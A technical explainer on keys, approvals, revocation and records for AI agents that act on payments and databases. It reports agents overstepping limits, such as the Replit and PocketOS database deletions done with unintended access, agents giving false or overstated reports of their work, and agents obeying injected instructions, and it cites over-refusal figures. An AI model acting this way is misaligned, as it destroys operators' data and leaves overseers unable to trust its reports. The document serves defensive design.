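# Controls on consequential actions by AI agents: keys, approvals and independent records

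## How an agent's action reaches the outside world

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary programs that, for example, search a mailbox, query a database or send a payment. Companies connect agents to email, databases, payment systems and cloud accounts, where one wrong call can cost money or permanently destroy data. Keys determine what the agent can access, approvals determine whether a particular action may go ahead, and records allow people to establish later what happened. The operator, the organisation that deploys and runs the agent, is responsible for arranging these controls.

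A single payment shows where each control applies. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox, its bookkeeping database and its bank's payment service. A clerk types a request to pay the packaging supplier's invoice for 18,400 euros, which is due on Friday.

### From the clerk's request to the bank

A language model cannot pay anything. It takes in text and returns text. The program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log of the run is the harness, and Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, draw its boundary so that it excludes both the model's weights and the systems on which the agent acts. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, describe the traffic as a loop. The program gives the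 model the available context, the model returns output that selects a tool, the program calls the tool, and the result goes back to the model until the task ends. (An IETF working group has since adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a successor, so details may still change.)

In the invoice example, the loop runs several times before any money moves. The harness sends the model the clerk's request, the operator's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, so the harness runs the search and adds the invoice to the model's next input. In another turn, the harness looks up the supplier in the bookkeeping database at the model's request. The model then outputs a short structured text that names the payment tool and fills in its arguments: the supplier's account number, 18,400 euros and the invoice number. This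 text is a tool call, a request to run a named function with stated arguments, and the harness can still discard it before running the function.

Harnesses differ in what they do before running a tool. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and a pause for human approval as possible steps.

Even a well-formed request needs a credential before the bank will pay. The harness attaches this credential, which is a key, token or certificate that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. In OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegated access, an authorization server issues credentials in the form of tokens and can record who approved them. The clerk logs in to that server and approves the access. The server returns a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token after proving its own identity. The token can name the agent, the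 person it acts for, the service that should accept the token and the scope of the permission. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the model itself must never have access to credentials because of the risk of prompt injection. In such an attack, the model treats text inside an email or web page as an instruction, and that text could cause it to disclose a key.

Some operators also install a gateway, a component outside the agent that its requests must pass through and that can allow, refuse and record them. Requests that the gateway allows go to the bank's payment service, which checks the token, applies its own limits and moves the money. The service's confirmation returns through the harness to the model, and the clerk reads that the agent has paid the invoice.

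| Step | Who can stop the payment | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | The clerk | The harness; the chat or email system |
| Model's output | The harness, by discarding the output | The harness; the model's provider, if the model runs on the provider's servers |
| Tool call | The harness, by rule or after asking a person | The harness |
| Credential | The authorization server, by refusing to issue or renew a token | The authorization server |
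| Gateway, if there is one | The gateway | The gateway |
| Bank's payment service | The bank | The bank |
| Money in the supplier's account | Nobody; the company can only ask for it back | Both banks; the supplier |

One fault in the harness can remove several of these stops at once and make the log of that run unreliable. The bank is a separate organisation, so its entry survives whatever happens on the company's machines. But the bank has little information about why a payment was made. Its entry can show that 18,400 euros went to a particular account under a particular token, without showing whether the clerk requested the payment or whether the invoice was genuine.

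The harness can limit an agent with a sandbox and with permissions. Gertler and colleagues describe the sandbox as the technical boundary of what the agent's code can reach, while permissions determine which actions inside that boundary the agent may take without asking. The sandbox would not stop a mistaken payment, because the agent has to reach the bank to do its job, so only a permission rule could hold it. If that rule makes the harness show the clerk a confirmation button, Kasselman and colleagues do not count the click as authorization unless it is linked to a grant, which is a permission the authorization server issues with a stated scope and period. They require this link so that the approval exists outside the harness's own window.

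### Which actions are consequential

The mailbox search and the payment travel much the same path. An operator who demanded approval for both would bury the clerk in requests, so somebody has to decide which actions deserve the trouble. Four tests serve for this:

- Reversibility: can anyone restore the state that existed before?
- Effect on outsiders: does the action reach people or systems beyond the task?
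- Value: does it move money, and how much?
- Access rights: does it change what somebody, or some program, is able to do later?

An action is consequential if it is hard to undo, reaches outsiders, moves money or changes access rights. Published scales use similar criteria. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades agents' actions by reversibility, scope (whether the effect stays within the user's own objects) and privilege (whether another party gains standing access). *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reserves its highest tier for calls that move money or send out a credential.

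A draft email meets none of the four, because the clerk can discard it and nobody else has seen it. Sending it changes that, because the text is then in someone else's mailbox. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, rates drafts as fully reversible and external communication as hard to reverse. A follow-up message can correct a mistake, but the recipient may already have acted on the first one. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes the general point that an action that can be compensated for later can still do serious harm in the meantime.

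Deleting a file that has a backup is a minor problem if the backup works, contains the latest version, and is stored where the agent's credentials can't delete it too. Otherwise, data is lost. *Can You Undo It?* sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, and treats recovery from a saved copy as a claim that depends on what the particular deployment guarantees. The tool's name alone doesn't show whether a deletion can be undone, and an operator who has never tested a restore doesn't know either.

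An administrator can reverse a permission change in seconds, but that doesn't undo what happened while the change was in effect. If a folder was public for ten minutes, somebody may have copied the customer list in it. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, has a separate tier for such effects, where a rollback returns the agent to its earlier state but outsiders may have noticed the change in the meantime. New access can also allow later actions that nobody considered when the permission changed. Access rights therefore need their own test, since a naive test of reversibility would only check whether the setting can be switched back.

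Paying the invoice meets three tests: it moves money, the money goes to an outsider, and getting it back depends on the recipient. An operator may reasonably let an 18-euro payment through but stop an 18,400-euro one, so the value test needs a threshold.

The tests leave gaps. Reading a bank statement changes nothing, but the clerk may still not have wanted the agent to do it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) therefore treats the sensitivity of data separately from the type of action. Five actions in the study still fell outside its categories and ran automatically.

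*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* gives little reason to expect agents to be more careful when more is at stake. Across 16 models, agents carried out planted instructions from people who had no authority to give them in 44.8% of runs when the request involved money or credentials, and in 45.9% when it involved something reversible. A control outside the model therefore has to separate high-stakes actions from low-stakes ones.

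### Instructions and enforced limits

Suppose the operator writes into the agent's standing instructions that it must never pay more than 5,000 euros without confirmation. The model receives this instruction as text, along with the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice. The instruction makes a forbidden payment less likely, but nothing in the system checks the model's output against it before the harness acts on that output. Gertler and colleagues call such guidance "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule".

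An enforced limit is a check that a component outside the model applies to the call. For example, a gateway rejects a call because its amount, 18,400, is over the limit, regardless of what the model has read or how it reasoned.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues at AWS AI Labs (2026) measured how well written instructions constrain an agent without such a check. They built test cases from rules of this kind, such as a $500 limit on transfers, and wrote requests meant to induce violations. Every violation used a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so a list of forbidden tools would have caught none of them. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out violating calls in over 98% of these episodes. With the rules in its prompt, it did so in 13% to 15%, and it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. The 13% to 15% rate applies to requests designed to induce violations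 and is a poor guide to how often an agent would break the rules in ordinary use.

A model can also fail to apply a rule because it lacks the facts. For example, an agent told to pay only approved suppliers needs to know which suppliers are approved. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which the prompt included general organisational rules but not the details needed to apply them. Adding the rules reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%.

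The pattern also appears in ordinary use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Most episodes (90.5%) wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible harm to a system.

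UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a well-known incident from July 2025, involving an agent on the coding platform Replit that was working for the company SaaStr. Despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a destructive change against the live database and wiped records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credential still gave it access to the production system. A credential without rights to that system would have prevented the change, even without an instruction to freeze the code.

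Enforcement in code also has limits. A check covers only rules that somebody has encoded, and it needs the relevant facts before the call runs. A cap of 20,000 euros would not stop the 18,400-euro payment to a fraudster's account. If a rule is hard to encode, an operator can have a second model judge each call, but that brings back some of the uncertainty. The guard model that Shang and colleagues trained for this purpose still let violations through in about 8% of the hostile episodes.

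### The agent's own account

After the deletion at SaaStr, the agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but according to UT Austin's slides, the restore worked. Anyone who relied on the agent's report would have given up on recoverable data.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how often such reports mislead. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in whole, and compared the final reports with the recorded tool calls. The standard was lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file counted as having opened it. The agent still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. About half of the reports from those incomplete reviews claimed a complete review, and most of the others did not mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete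 reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Reports from real work look better, but still not good. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports against session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of disputed claims, 69.3% overstated success.

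An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive, by repeating false information it received. In a trace from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message from the network and declared the task finished without checking the order status.

These studies concern code, file reviews and web tasks, and the error rate for payments could well be different, but reports of payments have the same weakness. An agent could write "invoice paid" after a correct payment, a payment to the wrong account, an order that the bank later rejected, or a call that never left the harness. Checking the bank's entry can show which of these happened. The harness's log is better evidence than the agent's closing message because it contains the calls themselves, but it too has a single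 author. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record.

### Questions for a design

In 2026, the US standards institute NIST was still asking industry how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to trace an action back to a human authorization. The questions appear in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). An operator can ask the same questions about how its own system handles the invoice.

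- What can the agent open? The clerk has one payment in mind, but the token may cover every account the company holds.
- Who can take that access away, and how soon does the bank stop accepting the token?
- Who decides that the 18,400 euros may leave? It could be the model, a rule in the gateway, the clerk or the clerk's manager.
- Where does that decision get recorded, and does the entry name this amount and this account, or only the goal of paying suppliers?
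- Who else saw the payment go out, and can produce an entry that neither the agent nor its harness wrote?

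## Which keys an agent holds and what each one opens

The credential an agent uses to pay the packaging supplier's invoice may authorize far more than that payment, and the agent may also be able to use credentials that nobody meant to give it. Both affect how much harm a single wrong tool call can do.

### Five kinds of credential

A static API key is a long string that a service issues once and accepts until somebody deletes it. It is a bearer credential, so the service accepts it from anyone who presents it, including a thief or a colleague who copied it into a script. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys "an antipattern for agent identity" because they carry no identity, usually stay valid for a long time and are hard to replace. They can also give an agent more access than it needs. Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, puts a password in each connection string, and nobody can limit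 that password to certain tables or to read-only access, as Datta explains in *Railway's security incident* (2026). If the company kept its books there, an agent that only had to look up a supplier could also delete every invoice.

An agent can also use the clerk's login, either by entering the password or by working in a browser where the clerk has signed in. The service then treats the agent as the clerk, so the agent can do everything the clerk can do, and the service's log records the agent's actions under the clerk's name.

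A service account belongs to software instead of a person. If several programs share one, it needs the rights of all of them, and the log shows only the account's name. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) constructs a teaching case in which a mail gateway records one more email from an agent's account than the agent's own log contains. Because a person may have used the same account, the records can't show whether the agent or a person sent the extra email.

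The scoped OAuth token from the invoice example is narrower, because it covers only stated operations at a stated service and it expires.

A short-lived workload credential proves which program is calling. A provisioning service gathers evidence about the running agent, such as its software and environment, and checks it against the operator's policy. If the check succeeds, the service issues a certificate or signed token that ties the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key, and it renews this credential automatically before it expires. The credential does little to define what the agent may do. The agent uses it to log in to the authorization server, which issues an OAuth token. An operator who wants a reliable name in the log and narrow permissions needs the credential for the first and the OAuth token for the second.

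| Credential | What it proves | What it opens | How long it lasts | Name in the service's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The caller has the string | Whatever the issuer attached to the key, often a whole account or database | Until somebody deletes it | The key's label or its owner |
| User's borrowed login | The caller has the user's password or session | Everything the user can do | Until the session ends or the password changes | The user |
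| Shared service account | The caller has the account's secret | Everything that any of the programs using it needs | Usually as long as the account exists | The account |
| Scoped OAuth token | An authorization server gave this agent a permission | The operations and the service that the token names | Often minutes or hours | The agent and the person it acts for |
| Short-lived workload credential | The caller is a particular program | Little directly; the agent uses it to obtain tokens | Often minutes or hours | The program |

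Many OAuth tokens are bearer credentials too, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. A workload credential tied to a private key is harder to misuse because the agent has to prove that it holds the key. It can do so when both sides present certificates to open an encrypted connection. But a gateway between them may end that connection and open a new one, and the bank would then receive the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

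Kasselman and colleagues therefore also describe signatures on individual requests. The agent uses its private key to sign each request's method, target and content digest. If something changed 18,400 to 81,400 in transit, the digest would no longer match. The bank must still guard against replay, in which somebody sends the same signed request again. It can do this by checking a unique number and an expiry time in the request.

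### How a token names the agent and the clerk

An OAuth token often takes the form of a short signed list of fields. For the invoice, an illustrative token might contain the following:

```
client_id: accounts-agent
sub:       clerk-17
aud:       bank-payments
scope:     create-payment
exp:       14:30 today
```

The field `client_id` names the agent, and `sub`, short for subject, names the person it acts for. The audience field, `aud`, names the service that should accept the token, while `scope` lists the permitted operations and `exp` sets the expiry time. The bank can read these fields and check the signature itself. Other tokens are strings with no readable fields, so the bank has to ask the authorization server what they stand for.

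Kasselman and colleagues require the receiving service to use both the user's name (`sub`) and the agent's (`client_id`) in deciding whether to allow a request. The bank can therefore refuse a payment because the clerk has no right to make it, or because the company never registered this agent for payments. The bank's log should also keep both names. With `sub` alone, the clerk would seem to have made the payment by hand, and with `client_id` alone, nobody could tell whose request the agent was carrying out.

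An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, such as for a job that runs every night. It then authenticates with its own credential, and no user approves anything. The operator has to decide whether the agent may make payments with such a token.

Even a token that names both the agent and the clerk shows only that the agent was acting with the clerk's permission, which the clerk may have given weeks earlier for a different invoice.

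### Narrowing a permission to one payment

The token above covers any payment the clerk could make. Token exchange lets a program hand in one token and receive another that fits the next step. Transaction tokens go further and fix the details of a single transaction. In the invoice example, the exchanges could run as follows:

1. The agent calls the payment tool with a token that names the tool as its audience.
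2. The tool needs access to the bank. Kasselman and colleagues warn against forwarding the agent's token, since every program that receives it could use it again. The tool takes it to the company's authorization server instead.
3. The bank has an authorization server of its own. The company's server therefore issues a signed statement that the bank's server accepts, and the tool trades this statement for an access token to the payment service.
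4. Inside the bank, several programs handle the payment. The first of them trades the access token for a transaction token, which contains the amount, details of the caller and a unique transaction number.

Suppose an attacker finds a token in one of the bank's log files or in the data left by a crashed program. With the access token, the attacker could start a new payment for a larger amount. The transaction token works only for a short time and only for the original transaction with its original details.

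The exchange narrows a permission only if the authorization server's policy requires the new token to grant less than the one it received. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the task, which usually arrives in ordinary language, into the specific permissions it needs, but their draft does not specify how. A server could therefore issue a token for paying any supplier, and every later exchange could follow the rules without narrowing it. Transaction tokens are also issued only after the agent has made its request, so if the agent requests the wrong amount, the token will carry that amount.

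### The status of the IETF draft and the NIST project

These rules come from a draft that combines standards companies already use. IDPro's *Assembly Required* says the draft began after new proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and other basic parts. It describes the problem as an "assembly gap", where others had seen a lack of standards. The draft's authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* dates the first version to 2 March 2026.

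The draft's central model is the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a set of functions that range from assigning an agent its identifier to checking compliance. An operator can spread these functions over several products. The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, adopted the draft. Zhao cites the group's first version, from September 2026, under the title *AI Identity Management System*. The draft is still a work in progress, and its requirements are not legally binding.

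NIST's agent identity project began with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper seeks comments and sets no requirements, so it does not give buyers a finished standard to demand from vendors.

### Working out effective authority

An operator's list of permissions shows what the operator intends the agent to do. The agent's effective authority is everything it can do with the credentials it holds, can find or can obtain by exchange. An operator can work it out in rounds:

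1. List the credentials that the agent received for its task.
2. Search everything the agent can read for more of them, including unrelated files, program settings, old logs and mailboxes.
3. Find out from the issuing service which operations, accounts and environments each credential opens. The label that somebody gave it may describe only what they wanted it for.
4. Check what else the agent could obtain with these credentials, for example by exchanging a token, creating a new key or resetting a password.
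5. Repeat the search with the new access, until a round adds nothing.

In the invoice example, the mailbox deserves more attention than the payment token. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read the accounts mailbox may be able to take over other logins registered to that address, even though nobody listed those services among its permissions.

A sandbox can reduce the total access an agent's keys give it, because a key is useless if the agent can't reach the service it opens. The operator should also check whether any of the keys give access to the backups.

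### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database with the hosting company Railway. An AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, describes an agent doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's data. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete the production database, along with the backups on the same volume, in a single API call that took nine seconds.

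Working out the agent's effective authority beforehand would have exposed the danger. A search of the agent's files would have found the token, and a check with Railway would have shown that it gave access to the whole account. The agent's effective authority on a testing task therefore included destroying the live database and its volume backups. A list based on the token's purpose would have marked it as harmless, because PocketOS had created it to add and remove custom web domains.

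*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, agrees with Crane's on the token and the call, and both print the same command. The agent's own explanation, which Crane quotes at length, is weaker evidence. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but it wrote this afterwards, in answer to a question, and we cannot check it against what happened inside the model.

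The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning that it had full rights. Abdelwahab lists narrower choices:

- An account token opens every workspace the user belongs to.
- A workspace token opens one workspace.
- A project token opens one project, and the user can limit it to one environment.
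- OAuth gives an outside application the particular permissions that a user has granted.

PocketOS's token was an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. His list of token types shows that limits did exist, contrary to Crane's claim. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the workspace and project tokens, as he describes them, restrict where a token can be used but not which operations it can perform. A token for managing production domains needs access to production, so a limit by environment alone might still have allowed the deletion.

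Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane says the newest copy he could recover was three months old, and he quotes Railway's documentation to show that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite. Crane's criticism of the volume backups is correct. In the Railway forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, someone apparently on the company's staff announces work to separate backups from volumes so that one deletion can't delete both.

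Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. By then, PocketOS had restored the three-month-old copy and was helping its customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back (post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab states that the customer has "all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery but didn't say how complete it was, so the claim of full recovery comes mainly from Railway. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* links the recovery to the disaster backups, which would mean that the data survived because there was a copy the token gave no access to.

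PocketOS's customers spent a weekend without their records, but the loss was not permanent, so the widely repeated story that it was is out of date. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since extended the same delay to deletions through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. A repeat would therefore do less damage, even if somebody had left a powerful token on a disk.

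### Keeping credentials away from the model

The agent could get PocketOS's token because the token was in a file the agent could read. A credential broker makes such files unnecessary by storing credentials and adding them to requests outside the agent. The agent sends a request without a key, and the broker checks whether that agent may use the service. If so, the broker adds the credential, forwards the request, and returns the response after removing any secrets the service included.

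The broker has to run where the agent's tools can't read its memory or files. A harness may leave the key out of the text it sends to the model but still keep it in a settings file. If the agent has a tool that runs commands, the model can use it to read the key from that file. This would break Kasselman and colleagues' rule that the model must have no access to credentials.

Railway offers something close to a broker. Its remote server uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to open. The server provides a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens, none of which are left on the user's disk. This arrangement would have kept PocketOS's token out of the file. But an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has opened that project to it, so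 Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that an agent using the server can't "go rogue". Crane, writing before Railway's changes, objected that the server relied on the same permissions that had failed him.

The remaining danger is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, from the example of a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to send its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

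An agent can make the same mistake with an invoice. Suppose a fraudster sends a convincing invoice with a note that the packaging supplier has changed banks. The agent reads the note and requests a payment of 18,400 euros to the new account. The broker recognises the agent and attaches a valid token, which names the right clerk and allows payments. The bank then pays the fraudster, who never saw a key.

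Agents are prone to this, as the experiment with planted instructions showed. Hiding the key wouldn't have helped there, since the agents already had permission to use the tools. A broker can reduce the danger by checking the content of a request as well as its sender, for instance by allowing payments only to accounts that a person has confirmed. It then acts as a gateway with a policy, and depends on somebody keeping the list of accounts correct.

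A broker also puts many credentials in one place, which makes it attractive to attackers. In October 2026, an intruder gained access to Railway's systems and decrypted customer variables, the settings that customers store for their programs. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), this affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Datta notes that such variables often contain database passwords, API keys and cloud credentials. One break-in at the host could therefore give access to accounts at many other companies. A broker that stores only static keys has the same weakness. If a broker instead obtains short-lived tokens when the agent needs them, a thief who copies its store gets fewer credentials that still work the next day, but the credential the broker uses to obtain those tokens still needs protection.

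### Looking for excess permissions before a run

An operator with hundreds of agents can't easily examine each one by hand, but software can compare an agent's declared tools with its task and flag any the agent doesn't seem to need. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources.

Their baseline was a trivial method that flags every permission. It misses nothing, but many of its alarms are false. The test scores each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of excess permissions that the method finds):

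F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method that flags everything has a recall of 1, so its F1 depends only on how common excess permissions are. On configurations from n8n, a tool for automating office work, this baseline had an F1 of 0.154, which means its precision was about 8%. Other methods are useful only to the extent that they beat the baseline on the same source.

Zhao gives the scores of a scanner that combines five simple rules based on guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation:

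| Source | How the researchers decided which permissions were excess | Flag everything | Rule scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Judgments by language models | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Judgments by language models | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | Judgments by language models | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| injecagent | The user's tool counted as needed, the attacker's tools as excess | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| sweagent | Declared tools that the agent didn't use in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
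| synthetic | Permissions that the researchers had added | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All sources | | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The scanner's best result, on the injecagent data, is its least informative because the needed tool always comes first in the list. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names, gets a perfect score of 1.000. The synthetic data has a similar weakness, because a method may only be detecting how the researchers added the permissions. On mcp and sweagent, the scanner did slightly worse than flagging everything. The sweagent labels are also doubtful, since a tool that an agent didn't use in one run may be necessary in the next.

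Zhao and colleagues also tested a language model that had not helped label the data as a judge. On the 1,182 configurations that both assessed, the judge scored 0.695 and the scanner 0.648. The judge scored 0.990 on injecagent and 0.972 on the synthetic data, but between 0.362 and 0.744 on the three sources that other language models had labelled.

After the researchers checked how they had built the data, an advantage over the baseline remained only for crewai and n8n. The two models that supplied the labels agreed less often on those datasets than on mcp, so labeling errors may explain part of the advantage. An operator could use such a scanner to decide which agents to examine first, but a clean result would be poor evidence that an agent has only the permissions it needs.

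A scan of the agent's declared tools would probably have missed PocketOS's token, because the token was in a file unrelated to the agent's task.

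## Who can take the keys back, and how fast

If a scan misses a key, the operator may learn that the key exists only from what the agent does with it. Somebody then has to revoke the key, and the agent can keep making calls until the services stop accepting it. Revocation means withdrawing a credential or grant before it expires. It can't help against a single destructive call, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but it limits the damage when an agent makes many calls, such as paying a series of invoices to the wrong account.

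### How access ends

The simplest way to take a key back is to let it expire. The bank checks the token's expiry time against its own clock and refuses the token after that time, so nobody has to notice a problem first. Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Static keys usually have no expiry time. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, GitGuardian, a vendor of tools for finding leaked secrets, retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

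The authorization server that issued a token can also cancel it before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for this. The program that received the token sends it back to the server, which checks that the token belongs to that program and then cancels it.

Whether the bank learns of a revocation depends on the kind of token. If the bank has to look up the token with the authorization server, the server can report that it is no longer active. But the bank checks a self-contained token, such as the signed list of fields in the invoice example, without contacting the server. After a revocation, the token's signature is still valid and its expiry time has not passed, so the bank keeps accepting it.

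Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, issues self-contained tokens. An access token that somebody already holds can still work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its ability to renew tokens, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which accompanies a white paper by the security company ERNW.

The bank can close this gap by checking the token with the authorization server on every call, which is known as introspection. This adds a request to each payment, and payments stop if the server is down. The bank can reduce the load by storing each answer for a while, but Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, warns that a revoked token then keeps working until the bank asks again. He suggests that highly sensitive environments store no answers. Entra ID doesn't offer introspection because Microsoft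 thinks checking every call would use too many resources.

### Revocation signals

The authorization server can instead notify services when something changes. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to send such notices between organisations, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines their content. The OpenID Foundation approved three final specifications in this family on 2 September 2025, according to its *Shared Signals Working Group* page. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines notices for events such as a revoked session, a changed credential and a changed risk level. It includes "robotic users", so the notices can cover agents.

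A revocation notice takes effect only when the service that receives it acts on it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore prohibit services from relying on a stored token or an earlier decision after a notice has invalidated it.

Microsoft has built such a system for Entra ID, called continuous access evaluation. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. In ERNW's tests, SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected a token within 10 to 40 seconds of an event such as a password reset. Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph, a common interface to many Microsoft services, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW measured each combination only three times, so the figures are rough.

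Limited coverage is a bigger weakness than speed. Of 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens the testers could inspect, 33 supported the signals. Azure Key Vault, which stores companies' passwords and keys, showed no sign of support. Software accounts, the kind an agent would normally use, have even less protection. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, signals for these accounts work only for requests to Microsoft Graph, and the developer has to opt in.

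With these signals in place, Microsoft lets tokens last longer, up to 28 hours, and argues that security doesn't suffer because events now end access. That argument holds only if every relevant event produces a signal. Removing a role from an account isn't on Microsoft's list of events, and a change in group membership can take up to a day to take effect. A security team that wants to stop an agent immediately should therefore disable its account and revoke its sessions, because removing it from a group may be too slow.

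### Calculating the exposure

The time during which a misbehaving agent can do damage has three parts:

exposure time = detection time + decision time + time until services stop accepting the credential

Multiplying this by the number of calls a minute gives the number of calls at risk. Suppose the security team needs 10 minutes to notice that the agent is paying the wrong accounts and 5 minutes to decide to revoke its access. The agent makes 20 calls a minute. In the worst case, the authorization server issued a new token just before the decision:

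| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Until the bank refuses | Total | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token that nobody rechecks | 10 min | 5 min | 60 min | 75 min | 1,500 |
| 5-minute token that nobody rechecks | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min | 20 min | 400 |
| Check on every call | 10 min | 5 min | 0 min | 15 min | 300 |

The calculation assumes the server issues no more tokens after the decision. If the decision comes at a random point in a 60-minute token's life, the average exposure is 45 minutes, or 900 calls. A 28-hour token that no signal reaches would allow 33,900 calls in the worst case.

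Replacing the 60-minute token with a 5-minute one prevents 1,100 calls. Checking every call prevents only another 100, and the operator could prevent as many by detecting the problem five minutes sooner. No token design can prevent the remaining 300 calls, because they happen before anyone has decided to revoke access.

Detection time soon accounts for most of the total. If detection takes a full day, an agent can make 30,100 calls with the 60-minute token and 28,900 with a check on every call, about 4% fewer. A survey commissioned by the identity security vendor Delinea suggests that such delays are common. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that respondents often needed a day or longer to detect the latest case of an AI tool or agent accessing data outside its intended scope, and that fewer than one in five organisations noticed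 it as it happened.

Even ten minutes can be too long. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault five minutes after it started searching for a leaked secret. An automatic rule can cut the decision time to almost nothing, but it causes more false alarms. The operator can also limit the rate of calls. If the gateway let through only two payments a minute, at most 30 could go through in the 15 minutes shown in the last row.

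Very short tokens have a cost too. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks".

### Who holds the power to revoke

The standard revocation request comes from the program that received the token. This works when an agent's software revokes its own token after finishing a task, but it is little use if that software is the problem. Other parties need their own ways to end access, and each party can stop something different.

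| Who | What they can stop | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| The user | New tokens under the permission that the user gave | Tokens already issued, the agent's own credential, static keys |
| The operator's security team | The harness, the agent's account and keys that the company controls | Tokens from other companies' authorization servers |
| The receiving service | Any call to that service | The agent's access to every other service |
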